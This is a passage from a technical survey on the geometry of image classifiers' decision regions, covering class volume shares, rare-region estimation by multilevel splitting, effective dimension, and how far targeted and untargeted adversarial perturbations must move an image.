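The last column gives true volume shares, calculated for very wide networks without biases rather than measured. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel value centres the cube at zero, and the cube's volume shares then match the middle column. With 100 hidden layers, γ is about 280 even for centred inputs, and one label gets more than 99% of those inputs in almost nine out of ten draws. At far greater depth, the same effect leaves the networks of Bartlett and colleagues with no decision boundary.

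The calculation also limits the implications of Daniely's theorem on odd activation functions. A network with these activations divides any set that is symmetric about zero equally between two labels, but the cube of raw pixel values is not symmetric about zero.

Francazi and colleagues also tested untrained networks on real images. A small convolutional network with tanh units and average pooling most often assigned about half of a set of dog and cat photographs to each label. With ReLU units and max pooling, it most often assigned all of them to one label. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a given class usually received none of the 10,000 images. They found the same bias in ResNets and vision transformers. The bias tends to be stronger for real images than for noise, because real images resemble one another.

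Training has to remove the bias on the training data. If a network assigns 90% of the images to one of two equally common classes, its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. In the experiments, networks with a stronger initial bias took longer to learn. But ordinary training rewards correct labels only on images like those in the training set, so it does not directly even out the labels elsewhere in the cube.

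### Random noise in trained networks

A brief search found no published count of the labels that trained classifiers give to uniform noise. The classes' shares are probably very uneven, because large noise images are alike in the features a classifier might use. The average brightness of a random image with 150,528 values is 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.0007, and averages over large patches also vary little. A network that relies on such averages would give nearly all of these images the same label.

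*Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) proposes adding a "null" class to a digit classifier and training the network to classify uniform noise, among other things, as null. If this works, the null class occupies almost the entire cube and the ten digit classes share the rest, yet no real digit has to change its label. The digit training data therefore barely constrain how much of the cube each class occupies.

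A decision region is simply connected if any closed loop inside it can be filled with a surface that also stays inside. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tried to build such surfaces from small four-sided patches, moving any corner that received a different label. They succeeded for every loop they tested in pretrained classifiers, at the resolution of their mesh. Random networks required more work than trained ones, even after the random networks were adjusted for their mean scores, which probably reduced the initial guessing bias. A region of any size can be simply connected, so the result gives no information about volume.

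### Estimating the volume of a very small region

Random sampling measures large shares of the input space well but fails for small ones. If a region has share p, the chance that m random inputs all miss it is $(1-p)^m$, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/m. If a million random images all miss the region, we can therefore conclude at 95% confidence only that its share is below about 3 in a million, and it could be $10^{-7}$, $10^{-80}$ or zero.

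Even a simple classifier can have a class with a share that small. Suppose a classifier labels a CIFAR-10-sized image "bright" if the average of its 3,072 values is above 0.6. The average of a uniformly random image has a standard deviation of 0.0052, so the threshold is 19 standard deviations above the mean, and the "bright" region occupies about $10^{-83}$ of the input space. Photographs vary much more in brightness. If their average brightness follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.12, a fifth of them are bright. A class can thus make up 20% of the training data but occupy almost none of the input space.

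Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such small probabilities with multilevel splitting, a method from the 1950s that replaces one very rare event with a series of moderately rare ones. It needs a number s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to the region and reaches zero at its edge. For the region of a label, this can be the label's score minus the highest other score. In the brightness example, it is the average brightness minus 0.6. The method works as follows:

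1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and compute s for each.
2. Find the level that the top tenth of them exceed, and discard the rest. In the example, this level corresponds to an average brightness of about 0.507.
3. Copy the surviving inputs at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move every copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the cube or falls below the level. The copies spread out over the part of the cube above the level.
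5. Repeat from step 2 with the new inputs. The second level in the example is about 0.512.
6. When at least a tenth of the inputs are inside the region, stop and multiply the fractions from all the rounds.

Each round reduces the estimate by a factor of ten, so estimating the size of the bright region takes about 83 rounds. With 1,000 steps per input, as in some of Webb and colleagues' experiments, the rounds require about 830 million evaluations of the classifier. Direct sampling would need on the order of $10^{83}$ evaluations to expect one hit.

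Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Because the network has only six inputs, formal verification had already shown that it could violate exactly 172 of 500 safety properties. Direct sampling with $10^{10}$ inputs missed 8 of the 172, while splitting found violations of them all and typically took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for direct sampling. The two methods' estimates agreed closely for properties violated often enough to measure both ways.

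They then estimated how much of the space around a single image gets a different label. The networks ranged from small ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 to one with about two million parameters for CIFAR-100. The estimates matched direct sampling wherever it worked. CIFAR-10 required more random steps per round than MNIST, presumably because the copies take longer to spread out in more dimensions.

In another test, they followed an MNIST network as it trained to resist l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1. They estimated the share of misclassified points near an image, with values as low as $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. The share within 0.2 of an image fell during training, but the share within 0.3 began to rise again after about 20 epochs. Counting failures among random samples could not have tracked changes at such small probabilities.

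These experiments measure errors around individual images, not the volume share of a label. The same algorithm could estimate volume shares if it started from the whole cube and used the score difference for the chosen label. The main risk is missing part of the region. The surviving inputs gather where the score rises first, so they may never reach a separate pocket surrounded by low scores. The estimate would then be too small, or zero. Webb and colleagues also have to stop the search below some minimum probability, because otherwise it would never end if the region were empty.

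### The effective dimension of a region

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) measures size differently, by how many random directions a search needs before it can reach a class. The target is the set of inputs to which the network gives the class a probability above some threshold, usually 50%.

In three dimensions, a random line and a plane almost always meet, but two random lines almost always miss each other. More generally, two random flat spaces almost always meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the surrounding space. If a random flat space needs at least d dimensions to reliably hit a region, the region behaves like a flat space of dimension D − d.

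To find d, Fort and colleagues start at a training image from another class and choose d random perpendicular directions. They then use gradient descent along only those directions to raise the probability of the target class. They repeat this ten times for each d, with new images and directions, and fit a curve to the highest probabilities reached. The value of d at which the curve crosses 50% is the critical dimension, and D minus this value is the effective dimension of the region.

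For a ResNet with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, all ten classes had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072. Searching along fewer than 72 random directions was therefore enough to make the network confident in any class. By contrast, about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance among the photographs in a typical class.

The mathematical basis is Gordon's theorem, which uses the Gaussian width w of a region. To compute it, one projects the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting image, so that only the directions in which the region lies count. The width is the average, over random Gaussian vectors g, of the largest product g · x for any point x of the projection. The effective dimension is $w^2$. For a flat space of dimension n through the starting image, this gives n. A random cut of dimension d misses the region with probability at least

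$$1 - \frac{7}{2} \exp\left(-\frac{\left(\sqrt{D-d} - w\right)^2}{18}\right)$$

as long as w is below $\sqrt{D-d}$. The constants are loose. If cuts of 72 dimensions hit a region half of the time, the theorem guarantees an effective dimension of only about 2,400, not 3,000. The gradient search can also fail where the cut does meet the region, which would make the effective dimension look too low.

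A region can have a high effective dimension even if its volume is tiny. The bright region fills only $10^{-83}$ of the cube, but a random line from any image eventually reaches it in one direction or the other, so its effective dimension is close to 3,072. This assumes that pixel values can go outside the range from 0 to 1, which Fort and colleagues' formulas allow. From an image with an average brightness of 0.5, a typical line would have to extend about 300 units to reach the region, while the cube's longest diagonal is 55.

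The regions in these experiments also do not have to fill the space, because the network may not be confident in any class. Their dimensions can therefore all fall together, whereas volume shares always add up to 1. This matters for interpreting the results:

- Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels had regions of lower dimension, even though they fitted the training set perfectly.
- Larger training sets, from 250 to 50,000 images, gave higher dimensions, and so did wider networks.
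- During training, confident regions became hard to find at an intermediate stage, and their dimension rose again towards the end.
- Averaging the predictions of several networks lowered the dimension, although it improved accuracy.

Fort and colleagues explain the last result by treating an ensemble's confident region as the overlap of its members' regions. When flat spaces in general position overlap, the numbers of dimensions they lack add up. Two planes in ordinary space, for example, each lack one dimension, and the line where they meet lacks two. If 20 random directions are enough to reach one network's region, reaching the overlap of three should take about 60. This rule fitted small ensembles surprisingly well. An ensemble still labels every point in the cube, so the result shows that confidently classified inputs become harder to find, not that every class loses volume.

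Effective dimension was also related to robustness. Fort and colleagues trained wide ResNets of 11 widths, each from 15 random starts. Networks with higher-dimensional regions lost less accuracy under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and made fewer errors on a standard set of 15 kinds of image corruption. Width may explain part of this, since widening the networks also raised the dimension. They did not test adversarial perturbations in this comparison.

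### Volume share and vulnerability across classes

A direct test of whether volume share predicts vulnerability would estimate each class's share of the input space in one trained network and compare it with the adversarial distances of test images from that class. None of these studies does so. Francazi and colleagues measure shares of data in untrained networks, Fort and colleagues compare the dimensions of different networks, and Webb and colleagues measure error volumes around single images.

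The geometric bound, which suggests that smaller regions are easier to leave, applies to points drawn uniformly from the region, and these can have very little in common with photographs. A uniformly random point in the bright region has an average brightness only about 0.0003 above the threshold, so a step of length 0.015 is typically enough to leave the region. A photograph with an average brightness of 0.7 is 5.5 away from the same boundary. A class with an extremely small share of the volume can therefore still be very robust on its real images.

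## The extra cost of reaching one chosen class

The simplest form of the geometric bound applies only to targets that fill at least half of the cube. The full cube inequality holds for sets of any volume, so it also bounds the distance to smaller targets.

### How the distance depends on the target's volume

Let V be the volume of the target region. By the cube inequality, the points within distance ε of the target fill at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(V) + \sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon)$ of the cube. If V is below one half, $\Phi^{-1}(V)$ is negative, and the target comes within reach of at least half of the cube once the second term cancels it. This happens at

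$$\epsilon = \frac{-\Phi^{-1}(V)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Reaching 99% of the cube takes a further distance of 0.93, whatever the value of V. The last column of the table gives the change in each colour value, in 8-bit brightness levels, when the first distance is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

| Target's share of the cube | Distance enough for half the cube | Distance enough for 99% | Change per value, in brightness levels |
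|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| $10^{-100}$ | 8.5 | 9.4 | 5.6 |

The longest diagonal of this image's cube is 388, so even a target with a share of $10^{-100}$ is within about 2% of the diagonal from half of all points. The distance grows so slowly because the tail of a Gaussian distribution falls off very quickly. For small V it is close to, and never more than,

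$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}}.$$

To double the distance, one has to raise V to the fourth power, for example from $10^{-100}$ to $10^{-400}$.

The guarantee is much weaker if the target's volume V shrinks exponentially with the number of coordinates n. If V is $e^{-vn}$ with v constant, the distance is about $\sqrt{vn/\pi}$, which grows as fast as the diagonal, and the MSE is about v/π at every resolution. With v = 0.001, the target fills about $10^{-65}$ of the cube at 224 pixels, and the change is 4.5 brightness levels per value. If a classifier assigned a label only inside the box around that class's own images, v would be the class's exponent, which averages 0.80 for VegSeed at 32 pixels. The bound would then be useless to an attacker.

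These distances are upper limits, and the true distance depends on the target's shape. For the region of "bright" images, which fills about $10^{-83}$ of a CIFAR-10-sized cube, the formula gives 7.7, but half of the cube is less than 6 away. Other regions are far closer than their volume suggests. Among 224-pixel colour images, those with no value above 0.9985 fill about $10^{-100}$ of the cube. A typical random image is only about 0.013 from this region, because about 230 of its values are above 0.9985, and only slightly.

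The size of the source region also matters, because half of the cube may not include any of a small source region. Suppose a classifier has a thousand labels that each fill a thousandth of the cube. By the same inequality, a distance of 0.08 is enough to move half of a region's volume to some other label, but the distance guaranteed to be enough for one chosen label is 2.5, about 30 times as long. Neither distance depends on n.

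### A theorem for targeted attacks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a theorem about data. It assumes that every decision region fills at least a share $V_0$ of the cube, where $V_0$ is above zero and does not depend on n, and that the images of the source class i have a density of at most $U_i$. Take any other label j and any MSE γ. With probability at least

$$1 - U_i \, e^{-\pi n \gamma},$$

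a random image of class i either has label j already or can get it through a perturbation with an MSE of at most $\gamma^{i \to j}$. As n grows with γ fixed, $\gamma^{i \to j}$ approaches γ, so choosing the label eventually costs almost nothing extra in relative terms.

The proof uses the fact that if a set fills at least half of the cube, its ε-expansion leaves out a volume of at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$. It has four steps:

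1. Choose a distance $\epsilon_0$ just large enough that $e^{-\pi\epsilon_0^2}$ is below $V_0$. This requires an $\epsilon_0$ slightly above $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$.
2. Expand the target region by $\epsilon_0$. The expanded set must fill at least half of the cube. Otherwise the points outside it would fill more than half, and expanding those points by $\epsilon_0$ would leave out a volume smaller than $V_0$. But they are all more than $\epsilon_0$ from the target, so their expansion leaves out the whole target, which has a volume of at least $V_0$.
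3. Expand the result by a further distance ε. It now leaves out at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$.
4. Multiply this volume by $U_i$ to limit the share of the class's images that are still out of reach, and set $\epsilon^2 = n\gamma$.

The total distance is $\epsilon + \epsilon_0$, so the MSE is

$$\gamma^{i \to j} = \gamma \left(1 + \frac{\epsilon_0}{\sqrt{n\gamma}}\right)^2.$$

The paper's own expression doubles the second term in the brackets, which makes it looser but does not change the limit.

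Choosing the label adds a fixed Euclidean distance $\epsilon_0$ to the attack. This extra distance is 0.86 if $V_0$ is $0.1$, 2.1 if it is $10^{-6}$ and 8.6 if it is $10^{-100}$. It becomes negligible relative to the untargeted distance $\sqrt{n\gamma}$ only if the untargeted distance keeps growing. In a wide random network of fixed depth, the untargeted distance stays the same as $n$ grows, so under the formula the ratio of the two does not shrink.

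The theorem also has the density problem of the original bound. For localised classes, it guarantees nothing until the perturbation is large enough to ruin the image, so an attacker gains little from knowing that reaching a chosen label requires only a slightly larger perturbation.

The assumption of a fixed minimum volume is harder to defend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that m regions have an average volume of 1/m, and that an accurate classifier has to give each class a non-negligible part of the cube, but they did not measure any region's volume. The smallest region can be far smaller than the average, and accuracy only requires correct labels on real images, which by their own estimates occupy an exponentially small volume. The "bright" label is a counterexample, because a fifth of photographs may qualify as bright at any resolution while the label's share of the cube shrinks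 by a factor of about $e^{0.06}$ with every added coordinate.

The theorem can still hold under a weaker assumption. The extra perturbation needed to reach the chosen class alone adds an MSE of $\ln(1/V_0)/(\pi n)$. For a fixed γ, its relative size therefore still vanishes if the smallest region shrinks with n, provided that $\ln(1/V_0)$ grows more slowly than n. This condition fails only if the region shrinks exponentially or faster. Nobody appears to have measured how fast the regions of trained image classifiers shrink.

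### Targeted and untargeted attacks compared

For each dataset and resolution, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took the network that had best resisted untargeted attacks and attacked it once for every target class. They used test images that did not belong to the target class and that the network did not already assign to it. The table shows the MSE at which 90% of targeted attacks succeeded, divided by the MSE at which 90% of untargeted attacks did.

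| Ratio of targeted to untargeted MSE | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average target | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed, hardest target | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30, average target | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30, hardest target | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB, average target | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB, hardest target | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

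Reaching a chosen wrong label usually requires two to four times the MSE needed to reach any wrong label, or about 1.5 to 2 times the Euclidean distance. The researchers also checked every pair of source and target classes and found none for which the attack was infeasible in practice.

The ratio falls with resolution on VegSeed and Food-30, as the theorem suggests. On ResynthDB it falls at first but is higher at 400 pixels than at 64. The researchers attribute such exceptions to numerical fluctuations, because the perturbations in those cases are extremely small, but a change of network seems at least as likely an explanation. The most robust ResynthDB network was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256, and a CLIP network with JPEG compression at 400. VegSeed has a similar problem, with an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and ResNet-50s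 at the other resolutions. Among the three ResNet-50s, the average ratio fell from 3.32 to 2.17 and then rose slightly.

They also report that the difference between the targeted and untargeted MSE shrinks steadily on all three datasets. This is weaker support for the theorem than it seems, because the MSE is divided by n, so the difference can shrink as n grows even when the extra Euclidean distance increases. The next table gives that extra distance, which the theorem's formula treats as a constant.

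| Extra Euclidean distance | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average target | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| VegSeed, hardest target | 4.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Food-30, average target | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Food-30, hardest target | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| ResynthDB, average target | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| ResynthDB, hardest target | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

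If all classes had equal volume, $\epsilon_0$ would be 0.93 for VegSeed, 1.04 for Food-30 and 0.86 for ResynthDB. For an average target, the ResynthDB figures are close to the equal-volume value, and the VegSeed and Food-30 figures are two to three times their equal-volume values.

Food-30 is the cleanest test, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every resolution. Between 64 and 400 pixels, its extra distance grew by a factor of 1.9 and its untargeted distance by a factor of 2.65. The extra distance would have stayed constant if it were a fixed addition, and would have grown by a factor of 2.65 if all boundaries had moved away from the images in proportion. The result is somewhat closer to the second case, so the falling ratio on this dataset is probably due more to the network than to the geometry in the proof.

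The extra distance is an unreliable measure of volume. If the theorem is used to convert distance into volume, an $\epsilon_0$ of 3.2 for Food-30 at 400 pixels corresponds to a share of about $10^{-14}$, and the hardest target's 5.7 to less than $10^{-44}$. But the theorem's distances are upper limits for points spread over the cube, while the experiment used photographs and attacks that may miss the shortest path. The step size was also fixed for targeted attacks but tuned for untargeted ones, which could have raised the ratios.

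In ordinary networks the extra distance can be smaller than the theorem's formula gives. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a 2016 paper that introduced several strong targeted attacks, reports average Euclidean distances on MNIST of 1.36 to the easiest target class, 1.76 to an average one and 2.60 to the hardest. The corresponding distances on CIFAR-10 are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51. An average target adds 0.40 on MNIST and 0.16 on CIFAR-10, while the formula gives 0.86 for ten equal regions. The MSE for an average target is 1.7 times that for the easiest on MNIST and 3.8 times on CIFAR-10. The relative increase is larger on CIFAR-10 even though its images have more coordinates, so the number of coordinates is not the only influence.

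On ImageNet, the same attacks could give a photograph any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of its pixel values. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, that is a Euclidean distance of at most about 2.0. The paper also found that the target's score rises almost in a straight line between the original MNIST or CIFAR image and the adversarial one. This helps explain why gradient attacks find a chosen class so easily, even if that class fills a tiny part of the cube.

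### Changing only a few coordinates

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) show how an attacker can reach any chosen label. They assume nothing about the volume of that label's region. They count the coordinates the attacker has to change and don't limit the size of each change.

Suppose m flat cuts divide an n-dimensional space into cells. Each cell has a pattern of m signs, which record the side of each cut on which it lies. Changing one coordinate moves a point towards the positive side of some cuts and the negative side of others. If these directions match the signs of the target cell, a large enough change in that coordinate always moves the point into the target. For random cuts, at least one coordinate is likely to match if n is above $2^m$, which is about a million for 20 cuts.

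Changing two coordinates gives an attacker far more flexibility than changing one. By varying the proportions of the two changes, the attacker can produce 2m of the $2^m$ sign patterns with each pair, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. This suggests that n has to be only about $\sqrt{2^m/m}$, or about 230 for 20 cuts. In a simulation with n = 250, pairs of coordinates produced about 35% of all patterns, and the share rose quickly towards 100% for larger n. So in an image of ordinary size, changing two values would typically be enough to move between any two of a million cells.

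The argument for a ReLU network with m classes starts with the attacker picking any input y that has the target label and drawing a straight line from the original image x to y. Along this line, the network's m scores trace a path made of straight segments. The attacker then returns to x and changes only m of its coordinates so that the scores follow the same path. The network is linear between one switch of a ReLU unit and the next, so each step between switches only requires solving m equations with m unknowns. Every step changes the same m coordinates, so the total is still m after thousands of steps. At the end, the altered image has exactly the same scores as y.

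The path can get stuck when it crosses a point where a unit switches and the new equations send it back. One extra coordinate gives the attacker enough freedom to avoid this, so the expected number of coordinates is m + 1. Shamir and colleagues did not prove that the path always reaches the target, because it might take ever smaller steps towards a point short of it.

They tested the method on an MNIST network with one hidden layer and 95.7% accuracy. By changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, they turned a 7 into each of the nine other digits. Many runs failed, so they made up to 1,000 attempts. They found no solution with 10 pixels. Since the method works for any network of this type, they expect such examples to exist with or without adversarial training, but they did not test this.

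This argument does not carry over to Euclidean distance, because thousands of tiny changes to the same 11 pixels can add up to a very large change. The argument also lets values leave the range from 0 to 1, so the altered input may not be a valid image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* kept values in range, and its attack still needed to change not many more than 11 pixels: 16 for an average target and 33 for the hardest on MNIST, and 13 and 24 on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet's thousand classes, the attack needed only about ten times as many pixels as for MNIST, well below the 1,001 coordinates that Shamir and colleagues' rule would give. Their method reproduces all m scores, while an attacker only needs the target's score to be the highest.

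### Why some classes are harder to reach

In Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' experiments, the hardest target class was about 1.2 to 1.4 times as far away in Euclidean distance as an average one. The differences between target classes are larger in attacks with a fixed limit on the perturbation. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), perturbations built with CLIP made other networks classify CIFAR-100 images as "bicycle" in 85% to 96% of cases, depending on the network, but as "road" in only 15% to 27%.

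Researchers have long suspected that volume is the reason. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) studied single perturbations that change the labels of most images. Most of the altered images received one of a few "dominant labels", and the paper suggested, without measuring the regions, that these labels occupy large regions of image space.

A rival explanation is that the perturbation itself looks like the dominant class to the network. *FG-UAP* (2022) gave several networks the perturbation alone, and each network assigned it the same label that it most often assigned to the altered images. This does not rule out the volume explanation, because a label that filled most of the cube would probably also apply to the perturbation.

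Newer evidence suggests that volume is not the whole explanation. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes untargeted attacks that pass an image through a small filter. For a ResNet with 1,000 labels, 39% of successful attacks produced the label "window screen" when the MSE was about 0.001. At about 0.01, the most common labels were "swing" (20%) and "mountain bike" (10%), and "window screen" was rare. A label's share of volume is fixed for a given network, so it cannot by itself explain why the most common label changes with attack strength. "Window screen" and "spider web", another common label at the lower strength, both suggest fine repeated lines, which a filter can easily add to an image.

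"Road" may be a hard target for a similar reason. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* suggests that networks recognise such classes by features like colours and broad patterns, which small perturbations cannot easily imitate. But these perturbations had to work on networks they were not built for, so "road" may be hard to reach only through transfer. An attacker with access to the network's gradients might reach it easily.

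There is more direct evidence that targeted attacks succeed more often when the target class is similar to the source class. In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) attacked three ImageNet networks with five methods. For each image, they used either a dictionary of word relations or a language model to choose the most and least similar target labels. Averaged over networks and attack methods, 46% to 56% of attempts reached the similar target and 39% to 44% reached the dissimilar one.

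The difference came almost entirely from the weaker attacks. Against one network, a single gradient step reached the similar label in 27% of cases and the dissimilar one in 2%, while PGD reached both in 99% to 100% of cases. Dissimilar classes can therefore be reached, but because PGD nearly always succeeded, the experiment cannot show how much farther away they are.

Other studies support this, but not conclusively. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) found that the number of attempts needed on CIFAR-10 depended on both the source and target classes. It conjectured that similar pairs are easier, but distances in a word hierarchy did not explain the pattern well. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compared successful and failed targeted attacks on 12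 models that process both images and text. On all 12, the source and target images were on average slightly more alike in the successful attacks, but the paper does not claim that similarity caused the success.

Training frequency cannot explain the differences on VegSeed, Food-30 or CIFAR-100, because each of these datasets has the same number of images in every class, but it may matter on unbalanced datasets. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that rare classes become less accurate and less robust as a dataset becomes more unbalanced, so their images are easier to push out of their regions. This does not show whether rare classes are also harder to enter. *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that most adversarial examples made from unbalanced data carry the labels of common classes, but this could be because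 most of the original images belong to those classes. ResynthDB could have provided a test, since two of its ten classes have about four times as many images as the others, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not publish its results for individual targets.

For a single image, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary with the chosen label is probably a better guide than any of these properties. A similar class tends to start with a higher score, which would make its boundary closer.

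This estimate is too short if a third label's region lies between the source and target regions. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that these two regions may not touch, particularly when the target ranks low in the network's scores. Suppose a classifier of CIFAR-10-sized images uses only average brightness, with the labels "dark" below 0.4, "medium" from 0.4 to 0.6 and "bright" above that. An image with brightness just below 0.4 can become medium with almost no change, but it must move at least 11 units to become bright. The dark and bright regions have equal volumes, so the extra distance this image must move to become bright comes from where the bright region lies. A medium image with brightness just below 0.6 is almost no distance from the bright region.

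## Error rates under random noise and the distance to the nearest error

An attacker who will accept any mistake can target any misclassified input near an image. The easiest way to measure the size of this set is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of many copies of the image and measure the fraction that the classifier gets wrong. If the noise is too weak to change what the image shows, this error rate also gives some idea of the distance to the nearest error.

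### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance d from the image, with the errors on its far side. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ in any number of dimensions. The error rate p is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and

$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

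If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, so the nearest error is $2.33\sigma$, or 0.23, away. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which for a CIFAR-10 photograph is 5.5, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

For error regions of any other shape there is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which also lies behind the bound on the cube. If errors have probability p under the noise, the share of noisy images within a distance ε of an error is at least

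$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

This bound reaches one half at $\epsilon = -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so if p is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within that distance of an error. A flat boundary attains the bound exactly, and no other shape can keep errors farther from the typical noisy copy.

The inequality applies to the noisy copies, and the original image can be much farther from any error. Suppose a classifier mislabels exactly those inputs that are more than 5.71 away from a certain CIFAR-10 photograph. Noise with σ = 0.1 then causes errors about 1% of the time, and a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from an error, while the photograph is 5.71 away. A very small region of errors may also lie right next to the image, where noise almost never lands in it. The error rate therefore gives the distance from the original image to the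 nearest error only if the boundary is roughly flat, and experiments are needed to determine whether it is flat in trained networks.

### The comparison from 2019

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares the formula with measured distances in five networks. Three were CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and one trained on noisy images. The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one of them trained on noisy images. For each test image, the researchers found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ from the image.

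Most of the results lay close to this line. However, each plotted point was the median of a group of 50 images, which hides much of the scatter, and the search covered only distances up to 1.

Ford and colleagues' individual examples fit the formula less consistently. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors 1.7% of the time. The formula gives a distance of 0.11, and the attack found an error at 0.12. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula gives 0.25, and a targeted attack reached that label at 0.19. But an untargeted attack reached the label "indri" at 0.024. If that boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri". Ford and colleagues report the noise rate only for the poodle label, so it is unclear whether the closest boundary also follows the formula.

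They also tested the isoperimetric inequality by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each image and attacking every copy. In all five networks, the median distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum the inequality allows. Another network with the same error rate under noise could therefore be only slightly more robust on noisy images. A much more robust network would need an extremely low error rate. At σ = 0.6, for example, a typical noisy copy can be 5 units from the nearest error only if the error rate is below about $4 \times 10^{-17}$.

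Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerance to noise and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, while adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. The adversarially trained network departed most from the formula, with its nearest errors farther away than the formula predicted from its error rate. Several boundaries at similar distances would have this effect. If nine mutually perpendicular boundaries each lie 0.23 from an image, noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 8.6% of the time, and the formula gives a distance of only 0.14.

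An adversarially trained MNIST network did not fit the pattern at all. It resisted small l-infinity perturbations much better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. It seems to have learned to threshold each pixel, which removes small changes but can turn larger ones into a full change from black to white. This thresholding makes the network far from linear.

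These networks are old, but *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) also supports the basic relation. It works in the other direction, using the margins and gradients at an image to predict how often noise will change its label. With two labels, the estimate is the flat-boundary formula; with more, it also accounts for the angles between the boundaries, so that noise crossing two of them isn't counted twice. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju report that the estimates are accurate for standard image networks. For boundaries with quadratic curvature, they prove that the estimate's possible error grows with both the noise and the curvature, so the method should be most reliable for weak noise.

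### Classifiers that seem stable

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, emphasise the opposite side of the relation: images can survive large random perturbations and still fall to much smaller chosen ones. Their simplest theorem concerns an image at distance ε from a flat boundary and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around it. The share of perturbations that cross the boundary is at most

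$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this is about $10^{-192}$ if the ball's radius is twice the distance to the boundary, and about $10^{-7}$ if the radius is ten times the distance. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, it is about $10^{-329}$ even when the radius is ten times the distance.

The other theorems extend this to whole classes. Suppose the images of two classes are spread evenly over two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.2 apart, and the classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat cut through its centre, so almost every image is about 0.1 from the boundary and on the correct side. With 3,072 coordinates, the classifier gets at most one image in ten million wrong, and a step of 0.2 can change the label of all but one in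 ten million. A random perturbation of length 1, ten times the typical distance to the boundary, changes the label in about 0.004% of cases; the theorems' upper bound is 2%.

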